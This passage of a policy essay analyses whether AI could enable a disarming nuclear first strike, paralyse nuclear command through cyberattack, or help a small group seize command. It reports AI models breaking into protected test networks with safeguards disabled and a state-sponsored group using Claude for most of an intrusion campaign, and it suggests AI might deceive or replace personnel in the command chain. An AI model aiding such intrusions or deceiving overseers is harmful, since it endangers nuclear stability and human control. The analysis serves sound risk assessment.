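Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to get from his evidence, which comes partly from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for making and launching the product, which accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of the old total. Total costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the product would also have to fall by a factor of three to five.

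Pimpale expects some of that further fall, because production costs include engineers' salaries and parts priced mostly to cover research and testing. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars although its components may cost a few thousand. But star trackers are expensive because manufacturers sell few of them and must recover their research costs from those sales. A programme of tens of thousands of identical satellites would spread its research costs over many units even without AI, and most of the price would then be materials, factory work and launch. AI should therefore save less on the mass production needed for a disarming strike than on prototypes and short production runs.

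The ratio also depends on how far behind the rival is. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to turn it into a working first strike. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would match the AI the attacker started with long before the attacker finished building, and could use it to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories. He expects Russia to be in a worse position than China, relying on open models several years behind the best.

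### Submarines

Sonar picks up mostly the noise of the sea. Software repeatedly tests the sound for signs of a submarine, and each test can miss a real one or report one that isn't there. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why reducing one kind of error increases the other. Submarines are rare and noise is everywhere, so a setting sensitive enough to catch a faint submarine also produces many false alarms. If the software makes a million tests an hour and one in a hundred thousand gives a false alarm, the searchers have 240 false contacts to check every day. AI can improve this trade-off, but Stefanick thinks any algorithm is fundamentally limited in what it can extract from noisy and partly deceptive data.

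He estimates how long the United States would take to find Russian or Chinese missile submarines in the protected waters where they are kept. In his example, five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, and ten American attack submarines search for them, each moving at 10 kilometres an hour and detecting anything within 10 kilometres. The assumptions favour the searchers, who know which fifth of the area each target is in and meet no resistance. If the targets stay still, finding all five takes 63 days. If they travel at even a few kilometres an hour, they can move into water already searched, and the Americans need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of having found all five by then is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

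In this kind of search, the chance of finding a given target after time $t$ is about $1 - e^{-t/T}$, where $T$ is the time needed to sweep the search area once. Software that doubled the detection range would halve $T$. To cut the search from 180 days to one, the attacker would need 180 times the sweeping capacity, for example six times the range and thirty times as many searchers.

Nobody forecasts a gain of that size from software alone. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and he calls that improvement evolutionary. The sea may also be getting harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it covers.

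An attacker that finds a submarine must follow it until the strike. Pimpale suggests using underwater drones. But each drone eventually runs short of energy and must hand over to another nearby, so there must be drones wherever the submarine might go. Stefanick assumes that a drone can signal over 10 kilometres, which means one drone for every 100 square kilometres. Covering an American patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would therefore take 100,000 drones constantly on station, with many more in transit or under repair. A tenfold fall in price would make this fleet far more affordable, but Stefanick thinks the submarine could probably still hear signals that carry 10 kilometres.

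Pimpale also thinks submarines might be detected from space. A moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites detect in some conditions, and in clear weather satellites with lasers might detect a submarine less than 200 metres down. Stefanick accepts that the wakes are real but knows of no evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow submarines. The defender can therefore keep its missile submarines deep and slow with almost no disadvantage, since they have little reason to go fast or come near the surface.

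Other countermeasures are nearly as cheap. Winter-Levy mentions playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home and guard them with mines, aircraft and seabed sensors. A defender can use the same listening technology as an attacker, and it is much easier to install and repair near one's own coast. Stefanick therefore expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least twenty years.

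Some analysts disagree. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) reports that Roger Bradbury's team there concluded that the advantages of missile submarines are likely to disappear within about thirty years. Asia Times reports a forecast of transparent oceans by the mid-2030s, and Chinese articles claiming that a new detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, who caution that such a system would need many layers of linked sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Horowitz (2026), testifying on China's undersea programmes, warned that public information about them is limited. The public evidence favours Stefanick and Sanchez, because nobody has shown a sensor that works across millions of square kilometres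 of deep water, though a secret breakthrough is possible.

But submarines have failed to stay hidden before. Soviet submarines of the 1960s to 1980s were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, and the US Navy became good at tracking them. Pimpale says the Navy could track almost all of them by the 1980s. Winter-Levy, drawing on research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Either way, Soviet submarines were exposed for years because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, and other states that assume their submarines are safe could be exposed too.

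### Mobile launchers

AI threatens launchers on roads more than submarines, because radar and cameras work far better through air than through water. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. States also parade their launchers in public, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them.

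The difficulty for the attacker is keeping track of a launcher after finding it. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker loses sight of it for 15 minutes, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce these areas, but a gap four times as long still means roughly sixteen times as much ground. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear weapons, so better tracking saves warheads as well as time.

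In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites tracking launchers, then used their detections to plan attacks. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could defeat it with cheap or existing measures. According to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a limited field of view. A launcher can therefore avoid detection in a wide search by parking.

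MacDonald's finding concerns both the cost of the satellites and the defender's countermeasures, but Pimpale's argument addresses only the cost. If AI cut that cost tenfold, from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, a superpower could afford the satellites. The defender could still hang netting over roads, dig tunnels and build decoys. A defender with 100 launchers and four convincing decoys for each would present the attacker with 500 targets. AI might learn to tell the decoys from the launchers, but the RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Lalwani cites, argues that AI could also help a defender design better deceptions. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites themselves, although that might start the war it was trying to prevent.

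FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) is gloomier, concluding that advanced technology gives the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces even when they move. The two views are compatible if a growing ability means finding more launchers but not all of them. A state that relied mainly on launchers would have more to fear from AI than one that relied on submarines, particularly if it kept the launchers in their garrisons. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attack would not have to track them. The obvious remedy is to keep some of them on the road, though this would cause more wear and more accidents.

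### Silos

Missile silos are protected by their concrete and by their large number. Cold War missiles were so inaccurate that planners gave them warheads of hundreds of kilotons to be sure of destroying a silo. Pimpale reports that Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College found in 2017 that modern missiles are much more accurate. Pimpale expects the average miss to shrink to a few metres. Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield. An attacker who halves the miss distance can use a weapon with an eighth of the yield for the same effect.

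Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 300 silos, and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Each silo then has a 1 per cent chance of surviving ($0.1^2 = 0.01$). On average three survive, and the chance that none does is about 5 per cent ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). If better guidance raises each warhead's chance to 97 per cent, the chance that no silo survives rises to about 76 per cent. AI may improve guidance further, but accuracy was improving long before today's AI.

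Pimpale also thinks leaders would find a first strike easier to order if it killed fewer people. Very accurate weapons could have yields low enough to cause little fallout, and a strike that once would have killed millions might kill tens of thousands. Low yields would be enough only against targets that the attacker can locate exactly. To destroy a launcher that might be anywhere in 300 square kilometres, the attacker would still need large weapons or a great many small ones. The estimate of deaths also leaves out the attacker's own dead if the strike fails.

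The defender can build more silos than it has missiles, so that the attacker does not know which are full. It can also launch on warning, which costs little but risks acting on a false alarm. Pimpale expects an attacker to get around launch on warning by firing missiles from submarines close to the coast. These could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and he thinks leaders would need fifteen minutes to respond. An attack on the warning and command network might delay the response further.

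### Missile defence

A disarming strike would not have to destroy every weapon if the attacker could shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation, which is why Pimpale calls missile defence the part that makes the scheme viable. The United States is a long way from having such a defence. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, the country built its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran, not from Russia or China. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of stopping a missile. If two were fired at each missile, the 44 interceptors could engage 22 missiles, with about an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one.

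Most of the difficulty in missile defence comes in the middle of the flight, when warheads coast through space among decoys that look like them. AI might tell them apart, but it would have to learn from data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can hide or falsify that data during its missile tests. Winter-Levy, who recommends Laura Grego's work on the contest between missiles and defences, thinks the attacking missiles have the advantage. They can come from unexpected directions, manoeuvre, or arrive in large groups, and a decoy is often much cheaper than an interceptor. He says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's arsenal.

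Interceptors in orbit avoid the decoys by hitting a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases anything. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of such interceptors, in the programme now called Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates how many interceptors the programme would need. Satellites keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the earth.

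Lair and colleagues estimate how many orbiting interceptors the United States would need to counter missiles from a field of 110 Chinese silos. They assume that each missile burns for 190 seconds. If the system needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 160 seconds to reach the missile, and at 4 kilometres a second it can fly 640 kilometres in that time. To keep one interceptor within that distance for each missile at all times, the United States would need about 250 in orbit per missile, or 27,319 for the whole field. Lair and colleagues put the initial cost at 118 billion dollars and replacements at 23.5 billion a year, since about a fifth of the satellites would fail or fall out of orbit annually. These estimates assume only one shot at each missile and a price of 1.3 million dollars per interceptor, which they think is unrealistically low.

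That comes to more than a billion dollars to offset one Chinese missile. If AI made everything ten times cheaper, offsetting a missile would still cost about $107 million, so China would keep the cost advantage as long as it could add a missile and silo for less. AI could also shorten the time between detection and release, but cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the constellation by only 16 per cent, to 22,985, and would leave no one time to check that the target was not a civilian rocket.

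China could raise the cost far more by changing its missiles. Richard Garwin, a physicist who opposed the similar Brilliant Pebbles scheme in 1990, calculated that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were 5 per cent heavier. An interceptor would then have 70 seconds to arrive instead of 160. The number of satellites needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance each can fly, so the field of 110 silos would require about 130,000 by the same formula. Pimpale proposes about 100,000. At the prices in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, that would cost some 430 billion dollars at the start and 86 billion a year. If his forecast is right, his constellation would cost a tenth as much and be affordable, but it would still be too small for that one field.

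A state could also counter space-based interceptors by giving each warhead its own small rocket stage, so that a late hit destroys only one warhead, or by launching cheap unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors. It could also attack the satellites. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors, though Lair and colleagues note that today's anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that space-based interceptors could not stop.

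Pimpale rightly objects that the figure of 27,319 satellites assumes all 110 missiles are launched. After a first strike, the defence would face only the missiles that survived. Stopping ten missiles from the same field would take about 2,500 satellites, a quarter as many as in the Starlink internet constellation. Missile defence that would be hopeless against a full attack could therefore be useful to a state that struck first, and its rivals know this. But the defence would also have to stop missiles from any submarine that escaped, wherever the submarine was.

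### How good is good enough

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, as in the earlier example, has a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all. Suppose the defender also has a hundred mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. Suppose also, for now, that all these chances are independent.

| Forces attacked | Chance of destroying each | Chance that none survives |
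|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 0.95 | 60% |
| 100 launchers | 0.99 | 37% |
| All 110 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 22% |
| All 110 | 0.9999 | 99% |

Each launcher is much easier to destroy than a submarine, but there are so many launchers that the attacker is more likely to leave a launcher intact than a submarine. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything, the attacker needs about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon.

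If a missile defence also stops each missile with a probability of 0.9, and every launcher carries one missile and every submarine twenty, the chance that no missile from a launcher gets through rises from 37 to 90 per cent. For the submarines it rises only from 60 to 64 per cent, because even this defence has just a 12 per cent chance of stopping all twenty missiles from a submarine that escapes. The combined chance that no missile gets through is 58 per cent.

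Pimpale would dispute the starting numbers, because in a surprise peacetime attack most submarines would be in port and the launchers would be in their garrisons. If only two submarines were at sea, the chance of destroying both would be $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. This is a serious point, and it makes peacetime habits matter as much as technology. But the attacker would also have to destroy every fixed target before anyone could launch, with no crisis to explain the gamble, and the defender could ruin the plan within days by sending more submarines to sea.

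These figures all treat the chances as independent. Suppose instead that the attacker relies on one sensing method, which works perfectly against all ten submarines with probability 0.95 and fails against all ten with probability 0.05. The chance that none survives is then 95 per cent instead of 60. On average half a submarine survives in both cases, but failure now means all ten survive, with 200 missiles. The probability of that outcome is about one in ten trillion if the chances are independent.

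Shared errors also put a ceiling on confidence. Let $p$ be the chance of destroying each of $n$ weapons when the sensors work as designed, and $q$ the chance of a hidden flaw that would let some of the weapons survive, such as a decoy that the attacker doesn't know about. The chance of complete success is

$$P = (1-q)\,p^{n}.$$

With $p = 0.9999$, $n = 110$ and $q = 0.05$, the attacker's chance of success is 94 per cent. Buying more sensors of the same kind cannot raise it above 95 per cent. A second detection method with different weaknesses would raise that limit, but much of the benefit could disappear if a single AI system combined the data from both, because an error in that system could mislead the attacker about every target at once.

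How high $P$ must be depends on what leaders would accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could matter well before it made a disarming strike possible. But a leader who accepts losing two cities on average must also accept some chance of losing all twenty, and shared errors may make that chance much larger than the average suggests.

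### What an attacker cannot test

An attacker needs to know $q$ more than any other number, but cannot measure it before a war. In reliability testing, if a system never fails in $n$ independent trials, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. To show that a weapon fails against fewer than one target in 10,000, the attacker would need about 30,000 successes in a row. To show that the whole plan has less than a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw, it would need about 300 complete rehearsals against the real enemy, each of which would be a nuclear war.

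An attacker can test some parts of a disarming strike separately. Its navy can follow foreign submarines in peacetime, predict where they will surface, and learn from its mistakes. The attacker can also fire its own missiles at test ranges and try its image-recognition software on its own trucks. These tests are useful, and several years of successful tracking would be strong evidence. But they can't show how the enemy would behave in war, because a sensible defender hides its best decoys and jammers until it needs them. They also can't show whether hundreds of separate operations would work together within minutes.

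A capable AI system could run millions of simulated strikes. More simulations would give a more precise estimate of $p$, but they would all use the same assumptions about the enemy, so adding more would not correct a false assumption. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and a good adviser would ask how that claim had been checked.

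### If progress is very fast

Decoys and quieter submarines help only if the defender has them in time. Winter-Levy considers it critical whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, the defender will be exposed at times, even if it would have been safe a few years earlier or later.

AI is advancing faster than some of the forecasts used in this debate. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the strongest models were already often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cheap military hardware could therefore arrive before the mid-2030s, when he expected it, although he also notes that research eventually slows to the speed at which people can run experiments. New interceptors and sensors, for example, would still have to be tested in flight or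 at sea.

How much warning the defender gets depends on which of its weapons the attacker targets. Mobile launchers are the most exposed to a sudden advance, because the attacker may already have the images it needs, and better software could find launchers in them without the defender noticing. Submarines are safer from this kind of surprise, because most of the ocean has no listening devices and software would have no recordings from there to analyse. The attacker would have to put thousands of drones in the water to find submarines, or tens of thousands of satellites in orbit to intercept a large retaliation, and other states would notice. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as something else, such as space data centres, but admits that a single spy could undo the plan.

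The defender can send submarines to sea and disperse its launchers in days, and put up netting or simple decoys within months, but a new class of submarine takes many years. The quick measures would probably be enough to restore the attacker's doubts, provided the defender knew it needed them. Pimpale objects that an attacker with better AI would counter each measure faster than the defender could invent new ones. This is plausible for software but much less so for anything that must be manufactured. The attacker would also have to be sure that all its counters worked, and each new defensive measure would add something else it could not fully test.

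Governments also add delays. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need far longer than laboratories to test a new system, rewrite their plans and train people to use it, especially when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. These delays slow the defender too, but a frightened defender can take shortcuts. It can drive its launchers faster, cut back on radio signals that might reveal their position, or let junior officers decide when to fire. Each shortcut makes a disarming strike harder but an accident more likely.

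## Whether AI could paralyse a rival's nuclear command

An attacker that cannot find every submarine and launcher might try to stop anyone from ordering them to fire. This strategy, called decapitation, could require far less destruction than a disarming strike because, as Lindsay argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), weapons deter only if a command network links them to political leaders. An attacker could kill those leaders, destroy their command posts or cut their links to the forces. It could also blind the warning system, so that leaders learn of the attack too late to launch the targeted missiles.

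AI might help a state physically attack a rival's nuclear command. Winter-Levy, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, thinks it could make mobile command posts easier to track, and airborne command posts and warning satellites easier to hit. But some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing where they are is of little use to an attacker. The curvature of the earth also limits how far away radar can track a flying command post.

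Most of the debate is therefore about cyber operations, in which an attacker enters an enemy's computer networks to spy, disrupt or deceive. Concern about these operations predates modern AI. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the film *WarGames* led President Reagan to start the Defense Department's first study of its vulnerability to such attacks.

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Analysts can use published physics to estimate how far a submarine's noise travels, but governments keep the design of their nuclear networks secret. An attack might also depend on a single flaw, which the defender could repair at any time without knowing that anyone had found it. Outsiders therefore can't estimate even roughly how likely an attack is to succeed.

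### How long the silence would have to last

Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might only delay retaliation while the attacker carries out the rest of a first strike. How long the delay must last depends on which weapons the attacker wants to keep from firing.

Missiles in silos have to be launched before the attacker's warheads arrive. In the earlier example of a missile fired from near the American coast, the president had eight minutes, so a ten-minute disruption would use up all of that time. Mobile launchers can survive longer, so the attacker would have to block the launch order until it had found and destroyed them, which might take hours.

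Submarines can stay submerged for months and retaliate whenever an order reaches them. Stefanick estimates that finding them could take about 180 days. An attacker relying on temporary paralysis would have to prevent the enemy government from sending that order for the whole period, while engineers repaired the network and officials looked for other ways to send it. A short disruption is therefore much more useful against a state that depends on launching its silo missiles quickly than against Britain, whose whole nuclear force is on submarines.

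### What AI has changed

The best public measurements of AI's hacking ability come from test networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers had not planted a way in, and both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict such use.

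*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also seen a marked rise in such attacks on real networks since September. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said they exploited no new kinds of weakness.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, including governments, around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that an earlier FBI advisory listed defence among the industries attackers had targeted with one automated tool. Just Security describes Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets, some of them government agencies.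 A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

None of this shows that anyone has gained access to a nuclear command network, and the FBI's list of industries does not show that attackers reached any military network. A criminal can try thousands of companies and break into whichever has left its security flaws unfixed, but an attacker on nuclear command has to get into a few particular networks, which are probably among a state's best protected. The test results are a better reason for concern, because the models found routes that the testers had not put there and progressed from a weak network to a strong one in only eight months.

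Military networks rely on encryption to keep messages secret and to show that they are genuine, so news about encryption is more directly relevant. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement by American security agencies on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to switch sooner to encryption that could resist a quantum computer. The next day, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The operators therefore seem to have some time to switch, though nobody has said how much.

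### Why a confident attack is so hard

Nuclear states send orders over several networks that use different frequencies and software, including some that use little digital technology. Suppose an order can travel by five routes and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and one open route may be enough for the order to get through. A state that saves money by using the same components everywhere loses some of this protection, because one flaw could affect several routes.

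Old equipment has been an accidental defence. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that many parts of the American system used analogue technology, which the government is only now replacing with digital equipment. He expects the change to make the system faster and more resilient but also to create new vulnerabilities. Schneider describes both effects in warning sensors. When many sensors share digital data, losing one matters little and software can discard a false reading from another, but the centres that combine the data become much more valuable targets.

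By contrast, states deliberately have only a few command posts. This gives a rogue officer fewer chances to order a launch, but it also means an attacker has fewer places to disable. Schneider concludes that command posts are the hardest targets for a cyberattack and that a successful attack on them would be the most dangerous.

An attacker would also probably need to get into the network long before the war and stay there unnoticed. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the attacker, the chance of staying hidden for two years is $0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$. If discovered, the attacker would lose its access, and the defender might also disperse its forces, or conclude that an attack was coming and strike first.

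Testing the attack is another obstacle, because a trial on the real network could look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, and the model would be only as accurate as the intelligence behind it. Even the owner may not know how well its network would perform. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that American methods of estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that NC3 would work under nuclear attack. If he is right, the network may be weaker than its owner believes, but a foreign attacker has even less information for judging its weaknesses.

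These uncertainties prevent an attack only if leaders take them seriously, and an attack that fails can still start a nuclear war. Schneider cites war-game research suggesting that access to an enemy's systems makes players overconfident, which is especially dangerous when the access threatens the enemy's ability to retaliate.

Defenders also use AI. The head of Britain's cyber agency said in November that AI was helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* argues instead that AI currently helps attackers more, because an attacker can scan thousands of systems for one flaw while defenders have to repair each device separately.

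That argument is persuasive for ordinary networks but weaker for nuclear command, where the attacker cannot move on to an easier victim. The defender can also let its AI examine the complete design, which the attacker has to guess. But a faulty repair could disable a nuclear network, so armed forces have to test each change and may leave a known flaw unfixed while they do.

### Retaliation without the leaders

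Nuclear states have long planned for an attack that kills their leaders or cuts them off from their forces. These plans make such an attack less attractive, but each plan increases the number of people or machines that could launch a weapon by mistake.

Alternate command posts do this the least, because they leave the decision with top leaders. An aircraft or another bunker can pass on the order if an attack destroys the main headquarters. But a backup is useful only if crews will obey its messages, so every additional post is another possible source of false or mistaken orders. The staff of a backup post may also have to work out who is in charge with little information about which leaders are alive.

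Predelegation goes further by giving subordinates the authority to decide on nuclear use in stated circumstances. General LeMay asked for it without success in 1950, and President Eisenhower's government later adopted it. An enemy then gains much less by killing the president, because others already have authority to respond.

This is risky because each of those officers must judge correctly whether the circumstances have arisen. Suppose twenty commanders have this authority, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly using it during a severe crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18 per cent. But the errors might well be correlated, because the same false warning or loss of contact could mislead several commanders at once. A cyberattack could cause either. An officer could also abuse the authority deliberately.

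Fear of AI could lead to more predelegation. Schneider expects that if a state doubts its ability to retaliate, it will keep its forces on higher alert and give more authority to the crews of deployed weapons. The state could do this even if nobody had broken into its network, because it could not rule out a break-in.

Britain instead relies on letters of last resort. Each of its missile submarines carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. Its contents are secret, so an enemy who killed the whole British government could not rule out retaliation by the submarine at sea.

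This arrangement can work only if the crew can launch without any further signal from London. The commander must also judge whether the country still exists. A long communications failure could look much like the end of the government, whether the cause was a nuclear attack, a cyberattack or a fault. But a submarine that is still hidden can wait and listen for weeks, while an officer responsible for silos may have only minutes before the missiles are destroyed. Letters on submarines therefore seem considerably safer than predelegated authority over silos.

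### An intrusion that looks like preparation for war

A cyber operation could also start a nuclear war that nobody had planned. Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which analysts call entanglement. Schneider describes nuclear policy scholar James Acton's argument that in a conventional war with China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack the other's shared systems. The attacker might only want to win a battle at sea, but the victim would see its nuclear warning and communications failing and might expect a disarming strike next.

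Espionage can cause the same mistake in peacetime. A government that finds an intruder in a shared network knows that someone got in, but has to guess why. Suppose its analysts think that they would find such an intruder in a given week with probability 0.9 if the rival were preparing a nuclear attack, and 0.3 if it were only spying as usual. In quiet times they put the chance of a planned attack at 1 per cent, and finding the intruder should raise that to about

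$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.03.$$

In a crisis, officials might start with a 20 per cent estimate that an attack was planned, and finding an intruder would raise it to about 43 per cent. If AI made spying so common that they expected a 60 per cent chance of finding an intruder even when no attack was planned, the same discovery would raise the estimate to only 27 per cent. More frequent intrusions should therefore make each one less alarming, but they also give frightened officials more chances to get the calculation wrong. An automated tool attacking many systems at once might also enter a shared system without the tool's users realising what that system was.

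Separating nuclear from conventional networks seems the obvious remedy. Schneider thinks it would reduce these misunderstandings but could make a deliberate attack more tempting, because the attacker would know exactly what it was disabling. In her view, the main danger depends on how a state arranges its networks:

| | Few large hubs | Many small hubs with several links |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | War through misunderstanding | Accidental nuclear use |
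| **Separate from conventional forces** | Deliberate first strike | Most resistant to cyberattack, but slow and expensive |

Schneider derives these hypotheses from network theory. The evidence from past cyber operations is more reassuring. She reports that studies of real conflicts, war games and surveys have found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent, and that people tend to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

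That evidence is a good reason to doubt that any one intrusion will lead to war. It applies less well to an attack on nuclear command during a major war, because researchers have no real case to study. Some states may also be less cautious than others. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that threatens a pre-emptive nuclear attack if its leaders judge that a fatal strike on important strategic targets is coming. Schneider thinks such a state might strike first if it came to doubt its command system even slightly more.

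### Third parties and forged information

The intruder might also be a third party. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, uses the term catalytic war for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two other powers. During the Cold War, people mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. Today the third party would not necessarily need a nuclear weapon, because it might be able to deceive one of the two powers.

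Johnson gives an example from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The minister's reply shows that a crude forgery can provoke a senior official into making a nuclear threat in public. But a threat on Twitter is much less serious than an order to launch, and the two governments were not in a crisis at the time.

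Johnson thinks that an attack on a nuclear state's warning satellites or radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, but that AI will make it easier. The late 2026 attacks only partly support him. Cheap, capable models are now widely available, but Britain's cyber agency says the new tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities. A group that can use AI to rob a company is still far from being able to make several independent sensors falsely show a missile attack.

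AI could more easily forge a video, a recording or an intelligence report. A forgery could change how leaders interpret a real signal from an infrared satellite or a radar, though it would not produce a false one. In the earlier calculation, finding an intruder was far more alarming when officials already thought an attack fairly likely, and a convincing forgery could make them think so. Johnson adds that people rely more on quick, intuitive judgement when they face too much information and unfamiliar technology.

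Forged or altered material might reach a leader through the software that sorts and summarises intelligence. Shanahan warns that using AI throughout nuclear command and its supporting systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. He wants governments to examine both the command network and the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that inform nuclear decisions.

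Schneider considers manipulated data more dangerous than an attack that shuts equipment down, partly because operators who discover one false report may stop trusting the whole system, including its true reports. A president who had just learned that a recording of a Russian general was fake would have reason to doubt the next call from Moscow, even if the real Russian president was calling to say that no attack was under way.

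## Whether AI could help a small group seize nuclear command

A small group trying to take over its own country's nuclear arsenal needs nuclear command to keep working under its orders, whereas a foreign attacker wants to disable it. The group might be army officers, executives of an AI company, or a head of state with a few loyal aides. Any such group would need the cooperation of people who could refuse, and AI matters mainly because it might replace or deceive them.

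### Who can order a launch and who can carry it out

In most nuclear states, and perhaps in all of them, the people with legal authority to order a launch can't fire the weapons themselves, and the people who can fire them have no authority to decide. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compare the arrangements of all nine states as they stood that year:

| State | Who may order nuclear use | Who else takes part |
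|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Officers who authenticate the order, then launch crews |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff, in roles that remain unclear |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official to authenticate |
| France | President | A senior general, and a separate chain of gendarmes who verify the order |
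| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping | General Staff, and perhaps a separate command for warheads |
| Israel | Prime minister with at least one other, probably the defence minister | Little public information |
| India | Prime minister | Probably the national security adviser |
| Pakistan | A committee of civilians and officers under the prime minister | Three people who each hold part of a code |
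| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Perhaps a few senior officers |

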